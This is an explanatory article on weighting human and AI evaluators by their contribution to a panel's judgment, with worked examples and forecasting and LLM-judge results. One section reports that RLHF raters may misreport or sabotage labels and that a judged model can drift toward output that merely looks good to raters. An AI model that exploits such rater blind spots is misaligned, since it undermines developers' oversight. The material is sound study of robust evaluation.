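# Weighting evaluators by their contribution, and how strategic evaluators can game the weights

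## What does it mean to weight evaluators by their contribution?

Contribution weighting combines the judgments of several evaluators, who can be people or AI models, into one. For items the panel has already judged, an organiser calculates how much better or worse the combined judgment would have been without each evaluator, then gives more weight in future to those who improved it. The method comes from forecasting research. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) introduced it for volunteers who estimated the probabilities of news events. It can work wherever the same evaluators judge many items and someone eventually learns the right answers.

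The oversight of AI systems sometimes works this way. Developers collect judgments of what their models write, both to measure the models and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters say which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Many people do this work. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). AI models increasingly rate answers too.

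### Why several evaluators judge the same work

Asking one rater is cheap but often gives the wrong answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people online to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A single rating agreed with the reference label 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority agreed with the label 80.6% of the time. An AI rater did better than the human majority, and a mixture of the two did better still. A human majority is more accurate than a single rater because when raters make mistakes on different sentences, the others can outvote them. For example, one rater might overlook a wrong date in one sentence, while another trusts a bad website when checking a different one.

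A panel also limits how much any one member's quirks affect the result. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exam cases, has three AI models from three developers grade every essay separately and takes the median grade, so one unusually harsh or generous grader has little effect. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) uses several physicians as raters for much the same reason.

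A training run needs a single label for each comparison, and a benchmark needs a single grade for each essay, so someone has to combine the evaluators' judgments. The result is called the aggregate, and it is usually the mean of the reports. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the current practice in fine-tuning language models as plain averaging, where every labeler counts equally.

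Counting evaluators equally ignores that some are better than others and that evaluators repeat one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven model families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models made the same mistakes on the same items so often that the nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. The panel's effective number of evaluators, which is the number of equal and independent evaluators that would be as reliable together, was therefore about two. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found a similar effective number for a panel of 32, between 1.97 and 2.23 depending on the task.

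Li and colleagues also looked for better panels of five and seven judges. They started with the most accurate models and exchanged at most two, replacing models that ranked between 1st and 6th on their own with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became more accurate, though only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A mediocre judge that makes different errors can therefore improve a panel more than a strong judge that duplicates the others. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) makes the more general point that a candidate judge's value depends on the panel it would join.

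### From the right answer to a weight

An evaluator's contribution is a numerical measure of that value. Suppose four reviewers, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, read a chatbot's answers to tax questions. Each reviewer reports a probability that each answer is correct, and the organiser takes the mean for each answer. An accountant later checks two of the answers and finds the first correct and the second incorrect. These findings are the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each item, and the organiser can now score the reports against them.

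The organiser measures an aggregate's accuracy with the quadratic score. In Budescu and Chen's version, applied to a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 minus 100 times the squared difference between the aggregate's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. An aggregate scores 100 if it was certain and right, 0 if it was certain and wrong, and 75 if its probability was 0.5.

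On the first answer, the mean of the four reports is 0.6, so the panel scores 100 − 100 × 0.4² = 84. Without Ada, the mean would have been 0.5 and the score 75, so Ada's contribution is 84 − 75 = +9. Without Dan, the mean would have been 0.7 and the score 91, so Dan's contribution is 84 − 91 = −7. The same calculation for the second answer gives the rest of the table.

| Reviewer | Report on first answer (correct) | Contribution | Report on second answer (incorrect) | Contribution | Average contribution | Weight |
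|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | +9 | 0.5 | 0 | +4.5 | 45% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | +11 | +5.5 | 55% |
| Cleo | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.3 | −7 | 0.8 | −9 | −8 | 0% |

The weights in the last column follow the contribution-weighted model of Budescu and Chen, which drops evaluators whose average contribution is zero or negative and weights the rest in proportion to theirs. Two items are far too few to justify such weights, and an organiser would want many more before excluding half the panel.

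Scored alone, Cleo's two reports earn 84 and 75, better than a constant 0.5 would have earned. But on both answers Cleo reported exactly what the whole panel reported, and removing Cleo changes nothing. A weight based on Cleo's own track record would have been well above zero. Many weighted panels use something like a track record. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), for example, predicts how reliable each AI judge will be on a particular text and weights the judges by that prediction. Such a panel can give a lot of weight to several judges who all contribute the same thing.

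The weights depend on the ground truth, which is more objective in some studies than in others. Budescu and Chen's volunteers forecast events, so the ground truth was whether each event happened. Jain and colleagues took their reference labels from other, better human raters, and Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 annotators. In both of these cases, the ground truth is itself a judgment by people the organiser has decided to trust.

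### Why the quadratic score rewards an honest report

Evaluators may know how the organiser will score them and choose their reports accordingly. Suppose an evaluator believes that an answer is correct with probability b, reports the probability p, and receives the quadratic score on that report alone. With probability b the answer is correct and the squared distance is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². The evaluator's expected score is therefore

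100 − 100 × [b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²]

= 100 − 100 × [(p − b)² + b(1 − b)].

The evaluator controls only the term (p − b)², which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals b. Someone who believes 0.7 can expect 79 points from reporting 0.7 but only 70 from reporting 1. This makes the rule a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

Some natural scores don't reward honest reporting. If an evaluator's loss is the absolute difference between report and outcome, rather than its square, someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, show how this can mislead an aggregator. In their example, one expert is certain that an event will happen and another gives it a 49% chance. Under absolute loss the second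 expert reports 0, so the aggregator sees two opposite reports, even though the experts' beliefs together clearly favour the event.

A weighting rule scores evaluators and then turns those scores into weights. It is incentive-compatible if no evaluator can expect to gain, under the rule as a whole, by reporting something other than their true judgment. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict version of this definition, in which honesty must maximise an expert's expected weight in the next round whatever the expert believes, whatever the others report and whatever happened before. The paper also shows that a proper score does not guarantee this. Because weights are shares of a total, an expert's next weight also depends on everyone else's losses, and under some standard update rules a false report can then raise the expert's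 expected weight. The definition only covers evaluators who care about the next round, and those who plan over many rounds are harder to keep honest.

### Who has a reason to game the weights

A strategic evaluator chooses reports to gain something, not simply to state a judgment, and what they hope to gain matters a good deal.

Some evaluators want weight itself, or the money and standing that come with it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had pollsters in mind. FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls into election forecasts, published ratings of pollsters, and those with low ratings could lose business. Theorists have studied this motive closely, perhaps because it is easy to express mathematically, as an evaluator maximising its weight. Freeman and colleagues prove that under certain weighting rules, an evaluator who cares only about its next weight does best by reporting honestly. They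 then ran those rules on data from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest and found that ensuring honesty added little regret, which is how much worse the aggregate does over time than the best single evaluator.

There is less field evidence that people misreport to raise their weights than the literature sometimes suggests. A common example is the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe 5%. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, interpret this as an attempt to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast. Roughgarden and Schrijvers offer the simpler explanation that the public dislikes being surprised by rain. If they are right, the example shows that experts misreport, but not that they do it to raise their weights. The evidence on pay is more direct. Cox spoke to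 contractors on OpenAI projects who described colleagues losing their jobs for letting AI do their rating work, and one who had been dismissed said they "just needed a little boost". Using AI in this way saves effort on a paid task. It is cruder than the finely tuned misreports in the theorems, but it still damages the ratings.

Other evaluators care about the verdict, meaning which answer wins or what the trained model ends up saying. They want weight only as a way to influence that verdict, so a scoring rule that makes honesty the best way to earn weight will not keep them honest if they value the verdict more. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under an existing RLHF method a single such labeler can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. The proof relies on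 a constructed example, so it does not show how often this happens. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further and treats annotators as strategic as soon as they understand the aggregation rule. There is little evidence beyond anecdote about how evaluators actually behave. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst output to sabotage the training, but that they were unsure it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

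The theory sometimes conflates these two motives. Hao and Duan (2024) describe labelers who want to pull the aggregate towards their own preferences, but their model assumes that each labeler maximises total weight over time. Their proof of honest reporting therefore covers labelers who seek weight, but not those who would give up future weight to get the verdict they want now.

The model being judged submits no reports, but it can still affect the weights because it produces the work on which evaluators turn out to be right or wrong. It can do this without planning to. Jain and colleagues point out that when raters cannot evaluate work properly, their feedback risks rewarding whatever looks good on the surface. Training on that feedback then pushes the model to produce more such work. The evidence here comes mostly from experiments with language models. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026)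 observe that AI judges may agree because they all favour length, neat formatting or fluent prose, and that nobody can distinguish this from agreement about quality using the scores alone. Their method deliberately changes such features and gives less weight to judges whose scores change in response. It cut the average error by up to 26.8% on tasks with continuous scores, compared with existing ways of combining AI judges.

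Very little of this evidence, on any of the three parties, comes from contribution-weighted panels that oversee AI. Budescu and Chen's forecasters judged current events, and the only explicit incentive on their website was a leaderboard. Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation draws both the labelers' preferences and the right answers at random, so it tests the formulas but not how people behave. Peer prediction scores evaluators without ground truth, by how their reports relate statistically to those of others. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models, but to evaluate and train them, not to set weights on a panel. The nearest case is probably Hao and Duan's 2026 mechanism for workers who rate AI-generated content such as traffic predictions, which has a proof of honest reporting and experiments on real-world datasets. However, it weights each worker by accuracy,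 not contribution, and for traffic it can get the right answers from nearly 40,000 detectors buried in California's roads.

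## How is a contribution measured and turned into a weight?

The weights in the tax example follow an algorithm that Budescu and Chen designed for a more complicated setting, in which volunteers chose which questions to answer and events resolved at different times over many months. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Score the panel on each item. In general the score is S = 100 − 50 × Σ(o − m)². The sum covers every possible outcome, m is the mean probability that the panel gave to an outcome, and o is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no question this comes to the same 100 − 100(o − m)² as in the tax example.
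2. Take out evaluator j's report, recalculate the mean from the remaining reports and score it again. Call the result S₋ⱼ.
3. Average the difference over the Nⱼ items that j judged: Cⱼ = Σ(S − S₋ⱼ) / Nⱼ. This is j's contribution.
4. Give zero weight to everyone whose contribution is zero or negative. Everyone else gets wⱼ = Cⱼ / ΣC, where the sum covers only the positive contributions. The panel's judgment of the next item is the weighted mean of the reports.

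Suppose four evaluators give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the event occurs. The mean is 0.65, so the panel scores 100 − 100 × 0.35² = 87.75.

| Report | Mean without it | Score without it | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.567 | 81.2 | +6.5 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.633 | 86.6 | +1.2 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 88.9 | −1.1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.733 | 92.9 | −5.1 | 0% |

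In practice, an evaluator's weight is based on their average contribution over many items. Budescu and Chen weighted only the 420 of 1,233 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions. When they tested the method on past events, they calculated the weights for each event from all the other events, so that an event's outcome could not influence its own forecast.

In live use, the organiser recalculates the weights whenever an event resolves and applies them to the next event. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues describe this version in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, for a university team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. An evaluator with zero weight can keep reporting, and regains weight if their average contribution rises above zero.

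### Credit for moving the panel towards the truth

The evaluator who reported 0.6 leaned the right way and still got nothing. Some algebra shows why. In a panel of n evaluators with mean m, the contribution of a report p to one yes-or-no item is

100 × d × [2(o − m) + d], where d = (p − m)/(n − 1).

Here d is the amount by which the report moves the mean. In a large panel d is small, and the contribution is close to 200 × (p − m)(o − m)/(n − 1). This is roughly proportional to the evaluator's distance from the panel mean times the panel's error. It is positive only if the report is on the same side of the mean as the truth. A report of 0.6 was below the mean of 0.65, so it pulled the aggregate away from the truth.

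When the panel is confident and right, nobody's contribution score rises or falls much. Budescu and Chen regard this as an advantage. Forecasters share information and assumptions, so on many questions nearly all of them do well or nearly all do badly, and an individual's accuracy on those questions is weak evidence of skill. Cases where a forecaster disagreed with the crowd and was right are more informative.

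The formula also makes evaluators compete. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the contributions to any one item almost cancel. In the example they add up to only 1.4 points. Some evaluators will usually have negative contributions even if everyone on the panel is competent, and on average only 220 of Budescu and Chen's 420 forecasters had positive ones. Because the formula divides by n − 1, the same disagreement counts about 25 times as much on an item with five reports as on one with 101. A simple average across items therefore lets those with few reports dominate, and an organiser whose items attract very different numbers of reports may want to correct for this.

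More accurate evaluators usually contribute more, but an inaccurate one can contribute the most. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, measured how much individual models contributed to combined forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. For Massachusetts in the week ending December 25, 2021, the least accurate of nine models contributed the most. It predicted far too many deaths, but the other models predicted too few, so it alone offset their error. Over longer periods, the more accurate models generally contributed more.

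Budescu and Chen found a similar group among 76 professional forecasters of European inflation. Fifteen of them scored worse on average than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, so an organiser who weighted people by their own accuracy would have had little reason to keep them. Yet their average contributions were positive. Their contributions rose and fell over time, which the paper interprets as a sign that their knowledge was useful only in some periods.

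### Weights from each evaluator's own accuracy

The simplest alternative is to score each evaluator alone and set weights in proportion to the scores. The four reports in the example earn 99, 91, 84 and 64 points, which gives weights of 29%, 27%, 25% and 19%. These weights are close to equal because even a poor report earns a large share of the available points. Organisers can shift more weight to the better evaluators by dropping the weakest ones first. *Who Judges the Judge?* does this for AI judges, keeping only a fixed number with the highest predicted reliability on each text.

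A much harsher method is common in risk analysis, where experts estimate quantities such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level. The true values may not be known for decades, so in Cooke's classical model the experts first answer test questions, called seeds, to which the analyst already knows the answers but the experts do not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the model in detail.

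For each seed, an expert names three values that the true quantity has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should land in the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the answers fit those percentages, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With N seeds, the test statistic is 2N × Σ s log(s/p), where s is the observed share of answers in a bin and p is the expected share. The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

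Calibration alone would favour experts who give very wide ranges, so a second score, for information, is higher when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted combination its best score on the seeds.

Suppose there are 20 seeds, and the true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in one expert's four bins. This matches the expected counts exactly, so the expert's calibration score is 1. An overconfident colleague gives ranges that are too narrow, and the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The colleague's calibration score is about 0.006, so the colleague would need an information score more than 160 times as high as the first expert's to get the same weight.

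Cooke's model rewards experts for knowing how uncertain they are. It ignores what the other experts say, so two experts with identical answers both get full weight. Calleo reports that critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule and that the weights depend heavily on the choice of seed questions. Calleo adds that seeds often share a cause, such as an economic shock that affects several regions, so one surprise can count against a good expert on many seeds. In three social-science studies, Calleo's baseline estimates imply that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) relays the advice that an analyst probably needs more than ten seeds, though every extra question takes up the experts' time.

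For evaluators who only answer yes or no, there is an exact result. If evaluators err independently, each has a known probability p of being right, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, then the most accurate rule is a vote in which each evaluator has the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with the rule that weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. A "yes" from that voter multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p). When votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

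Log-odds weights strongly favour very accurate evaluators. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time has 0.41. Five 60% evaluators who all agree have a combined weight of 2.03, so one 90% evaluator outvotes them. An evaluator who is right 50% of the time has zero weight, and one below 50% has a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". If everyone is equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule is an ordinary majority vote, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves for language models.

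The formula's weak point is its assumption that evaluators make mistakes independently. If two evaluators always make the same mistakes, the formula counts the same evidence twice, which is a serious problem for panels like Kohli's nine AI judges.

### Joining last, joining in turn, or joining in every order

Budescu and Chen's algorithm measures an evaluator's contribution as what they would add by reporting after everyone else. Statisticians call this a leave-one-out measure. An organiser could instead give credit in the order in which people actually report, as some prediction markets do. The market shows a current probability, which anyone can change. Once the answer is known, a participant's reward is the score of the probability they entered minus the score of the one it replaced.

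With the quadratic score, someone who moves the market from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 99 − 75 = 24 points if the event occurs. The same forecast earns 8 points if the market already stands at 0.7, and nothing if it already stands at 0.9. Sequential credit rewards people for bringing new information early and gives them nothing for repeating it. However, an evaluator's credit then depends on when they arrived, which may have little to do with skill.

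The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every order in which the evaluators could have joined. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players. If v(T) is the score of a panel T that does not include evaluator j, and t is the number of people in T, then j's value is

φⱼ = Σ [t!(n − t − 1)!/n!] × [v(T with j) − v(T)],

summed over all such panels, including the empty one. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, applied it to the examples that train a machine learning model, and list three conditions for fair credit. Someone who never changes the score gets nothing, two people who always add the same amount get the same credit, and credit for several items is the sum of the credit for each. Apart from a constant factor, only the Shapley value meets all three.

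Applying it to the four reports requires choosing an output for a panel with no members. If that output is 0.5, the empty panel scores 75, and the values are as follows.

| Report | Weight by own score | Leave-one-out contribution | Weight | Shapley value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% | +6.5 | 85% | +13.0 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 27% | +1.2 | 15% | +6.2 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 25% | −1.1 | 0% | +1.9 | 9% |
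| 0.4 | 19% | −5.1 | 0% | −8.4 | 0% |

The Shapley values add up to 12.75, which is how much the full panel improved on a score of 75. The evaluator who reported 0.6 now has a positive value, because in many orders that report is added when the panel is empty or contains only the person who said 0.4, and in those cases it raises the score.

The choice of measure can decide who stays on a panel. Kim and colleagues scored ten COVID-19 models by their leave-one-out contributions and by a variant of the Shapley value that leaves out the empty panel. An organiser who dropped every model with a negative score would remove five under leave-one-out but only two under the Shapley variant. Kim and colleagues explain that it is harder for a model to add something once all the others are already there.

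Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because it involves every subset of the panel. A panel of ten evaluators has 1,024 subsets, and a panel of thirty has more than a billion. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the values by adding members one at a time in random orders and averaging how much each member changes the score. They stop partway through an order once the remaining members can hardly change the score.

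The difference between the measures is clearest when two good evaluators give identical reports. Suppose a fifth person joins the example and also reports 0.9. The mean rises to 0.7 and the score to 91. Removing either of the two brings the score back only to 87.75, because the other's report still raises the mean. Each now has a contribution of 3.25, half of what the original evaluator had alone. Removing both would lower the score by 9.8 points, more than the 6.5-point sum of their separate contributions.

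In that case the second copy still moves the mean, so the contributions don't fall to zero. They do fall to zero when a copy adds nothing. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes a model of training data in which one example of each kind is enough. If there are at least two of every kind, every example has a leave-one-out value of zero, although removing all of them would be disastrous. The Shapley value instead divides the credit for each kind equally among its examples.

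This sort of difference had a practical effect when Ghorbani and Zou searched three data sets for wrongly labelled examples, checking the least valuable examples first. Searching by Shapley value found the errors fastest in all three. Searching by leave-one-out value worked reasonably well in one and was about as good as random inspection in the other two. But *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that equal division can give half the credit to someone who merely copies another's work.

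### Reliability from agreement alone

All of these methods need right answers for at least some items. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate evaluators' reliability without any right answers, using the pattern of agreement among the evaluators.

An organiser can sometimes work out how accurate evaluators are from how often they agree. Suppose three evaluators answer yes-or-no questions, err independently, and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The organiser doesn't know these figures, but can see that the first two agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If p is the probability that an evaluator is right, then because the errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of the two evaluators' values of 2p − 1. The first evaluator's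 value is therefore the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.8, so p = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. The agreement rates would be the same if the evaluators were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the organiser also has to assume that most evaluators do better than chance.

With more evaluators and noisy data, Dawid and Skene's method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each evaluator's reliability from how often they match those answers. It then uses those reliabilities to calculate how probable each answer is, re-estimates the reliabilities from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. The original method estimates a full table of error rates for each evaluator, including how often they say "B" when the truth is "A".

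In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version, with one reliability per evaluator, to combine the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions. They converted the reliabilities into log-odds weights. The weighted panel answered 76.9% of the questions correctly when the reliabilities were estimated without known answers, and 76.2% when they were estimated from known answers. The difference is too small to show that either method is better, so doing without known answers did not measurably reduce accuracy.

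This method rewards agreement with other evaluators who also seem reliable. Such agreement is a good sign of accuracy only if evaluators rarely make the same mistakes. Rozza and colleagues found that their models agreed on wrong answers more often than independence would predict, and that the panel's average confidence in its answers was 99.1%, far above its accuracy. Kohli found that on one data set, the majority vote of nine judges was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if judges with the same error rates had erred independently. Across four data sets, neither Dawid and Skene's method nor weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of such a gap.

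### How many items does a contribution need?

Any weight based on a short record partly reflects luck. With log-odds weights, someone who gets all of the first ten items right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which cannot exceed 0.5. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) keeps the logarithm but adds a small constant to the shares of right and wrong answers so that the weight stays finite.

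Contributions are always finite, but they are noisy. Suppose four evaluators always report 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for unrelated events that each have a 70% chance of occurring. The evaluator who says 0.7 is exactly right and should get all the weight. This evaluator's contribution is +2.8 for each event that occurs and −3.9 for each one that doesn't, so the average is positive only if more than 58% of the events occur. After ten events, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer have occurred. Budescu and Chen's rule would then drop the best evaluator and give all the weight to the one who says 0.5, who is furthest from the truth. The chance of dropping the best evaluator is still about 5% after 50 events and falls below 1% only after 100.

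Larger differences in skill take fewer events to detect, but events with a common cause provide less information than the same number of independent events, as with Cooke's seed questions. Budescu and Chen's threshold of ten items therefore looks low for telling apart evaluators of similar ability, and Chen and colleagues used twenty. Shapley values don't necessarily solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that contributions to very small panels sometimes varied a great deal, which can make the average over all panels unstable. Missing forecasts made the models even harder to compare.

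A threshold also discards what newcomers know. Budescu and Chen suggest replacing it with a gradual transition, in which an evaluator's contribution is W times the measured value plus (1 − W) times a constant, such as an equal share. W starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as the evaluator's record grows. Newcomers would then count from their first item, and a few lucky or unlucky results would change their weight only slightly.

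## Do contribution weights beat counting everyone equally?

Contribution weights have usually beaten a plain average in tests on human forecasters, sometimes by a wide margin. The researchers who invented the method ran most of these tests, which involved far more people than the handful of AI judges on a typical panel. The evidence from AI judges is less encouraging, mainly because these judges tend to make the same mistakes.

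### Volunteers forecasting the news

The forecasts in Budescu and Chen's first study came from a public website that asked volunteers about events in business, economics, military affairs, policy and politics. By January 2012, 1,233 people, most of them novices, had forecast 104 events. The 420 who had answered at least ten questions averaged 23.

| Method | People with weight | Mean score | Worst event |
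|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 88.3 | 39.9 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 220 | 86.5 | 39.5 |
| Equal weights, at least ten answers | 420 | 83.7 | 41.6 |
| Equal weights, everyone | 1,233 | 83.6 | 42.8 |
| Weights from own accuracy, top half | 220 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| Weights from own accuracy | 420 | 77.4 | 25.3 |

In Budescu and Chen's study, equal weights fell 16.3 points short of a perfect 100 on a quadratic score, and contribution weights closed 4.5 points of that gap, or 28%. About 60% of that gain came from leaving people out, and the rest from weighting the remaining people unequally. With a logarithmic score, contribution weights closed only 7% of the gap.

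Weights based on people's own accuracy did worse than equal weights, which is harder to explain. Weights proportional to the accuracy scores would be nearly equal, so the panel would score about the same as a plain average. Budescu and Chen's version scored six points lower, so it must have used much more uneven weights. The result may reflect that choice more than any general weakness of weighting by track record.

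The weights for each event in this first test also drew on all the other events, including later ones, which a live panel could not use. Budescu and Chen therefore added 90 new events and set the weights using only events that had already resolved. The contribution-weighted panel scored 87.9 on average, compared with 83.6 for the equally weighted panel, and did better on 71 of the 90 events. The paper reports this as a 39% improvement, but its own formula gives 26% for those mean scores.

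The gains varied a lot by subject when Budescu and Chen calculated separate weights for each. Scores rose from 85.4 to 92.5 on military events and from 84.3 to 91.1 on politics, but hardly changed on business. On economics they fell from 83.7 to 78.6, not far above the 75 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. The initial economics weights were based on only 16 past events, and on average fewer than ten people had positive contributions, some of whom had probably been lucky.

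### Professional economists

The second study used the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which asks for the probabilities of different ranges of inflation and economic growth. Budescu and Chen analysed nine-month-ahead forecasts that 90 people made between 1999 and 2011. They grouped the answers into seven ranges and set each year's weights from earlier years only. Someone who gave all seven ranges the same probability would score 57.2.

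For inflation, equal weights scored 57.9 and contribution weights 61.0. For growth in gross domestic product (GDP), equal weights scored 53.4 and contribution weights 54.5, so both did worse than treating every range as equally likely. Weighting can't add knowledge that the panel lacks. Skill didn't transfer well between the two subjects, as 41% of the forecasters contributed positively on one and not on the other. An organiser who used inflation weights for GDP would therefore often have favoured the wrong people.

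Budescu and Chen then tried smaller panels for inflation. The six highest contributors, weighted equally, gave the best score, 62.6. With the panel already chosen, weighting those six by contribution lowered the score to 61.6. Panels of one or two did worse than the plain average of everyone. Six was the best of many sizes they tried on the same twelve years of forecasts, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new data.

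### A tournament over several years

*Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on a much larger geopolitical forecasting tournament. Participants worked alone or in teams. Some had training in probabilistic reasoning, and in the second year some teams had professional coaches. A talk by Chen and colleagues gives each group's scores. With equal weights, every group scored below 100, and the last column below shows how much of that shortfall contribution weights removed.

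| Group | Equal weights | Weights from own accuracy | Contribution weights | Distance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, alone, untrained | 88.0 | 90.7 | 94.1 | 51% |
| 2012–13, alone, trained | 90.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 64% |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 90.8 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 48% |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 93.1 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 60% |
| 2013–14, alone, untrained | 89.8 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 38% |
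| 2013–14, alone, trained | 90.7 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 29% |
| 2013–14, teams, no coach | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 10% |
| 2013–14, teams, coached | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 11% |

Contribution weights scored best in all eight groups. The 2016 paper concludes that the method performs better when forecasters gain expertise through training and teamwork. That fits the first year's scores, but in the second year the method added least for teams, which were already the most accurate groups. Team members discuss the questions, so their forecasts may become so similar that weights hardly matter. But members of first-year teams also discussed the questions, and weighting helped those teams a great deal.

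Weights based on each person's own accuracy beat equal weights in seven of the eight groups, the opposite of the first study's result. For second-year teams without a coach, contribution weights beat these accuracy weights by only 0.1 points. An organiser with a good record of each evaluator's accuracy might therefore get much of the benefit without calculating contributions.

Weighting may also save money, based on the tournament data. In one test, Chen and colleagues used 25 practice questions to choose the 20 highest contributors among the trained individuals. This panel scored 95.3 and would have saved 57% of the cost of asking everyone. When they randomly cut the panel to 15 people and used 40 practice questions, it scored 94.0 and would have saved 46%.

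### Why a plain average is hard to beat

Institutions that combine forecasts often use a plain average, and *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) treats it as the benchmark for inflation surveys. Estimated weights have failed to beat it so often that researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that equal weights are the best possible if all forecasters are equally accurate on average and every pair disagrees to the same expected degree. Real panels rarely meet these conditions exactly, but equal weights can still perform better because an organiser has to estimate any other weights from limited data.

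A small example shows how much data this can take. Suppose two forecasters make unbiased estimates of some quantity, their errors are unrelated, and the error variances are 1 and 1.5. The best weight for the first forecaster is 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6, which gives the combined estimate an expected squared error of 0.6. Any other weight w adds

(w − 0.6)² × (1 + 1.5).

Equal weights therefore add 0.1² × 2.5 = 0.025 to the expected squared error, an increase of only 4%. Estimated weights beat equal weights only if they typically miss the best weight by less than 0.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, reaching that accuracy takes about 23 past items. If the second variance is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the best weight is 0.545 and beating equal weights takes about 120 items. A larger panel has more weights to estimate from the same items.

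*Synergy in fertility forecasting* (2020) cites earlier work deriving when equal weights beat regression weights, and notes that equal weights can have an advantage when models fit the data poorly. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) explains that weighting by contribution is also difficult on very easy or very hard tasks, because people perform too similarly for anyone to stand out. Groups trying to identify their experts often rely on misleading signs such as confidence or talkativeness.

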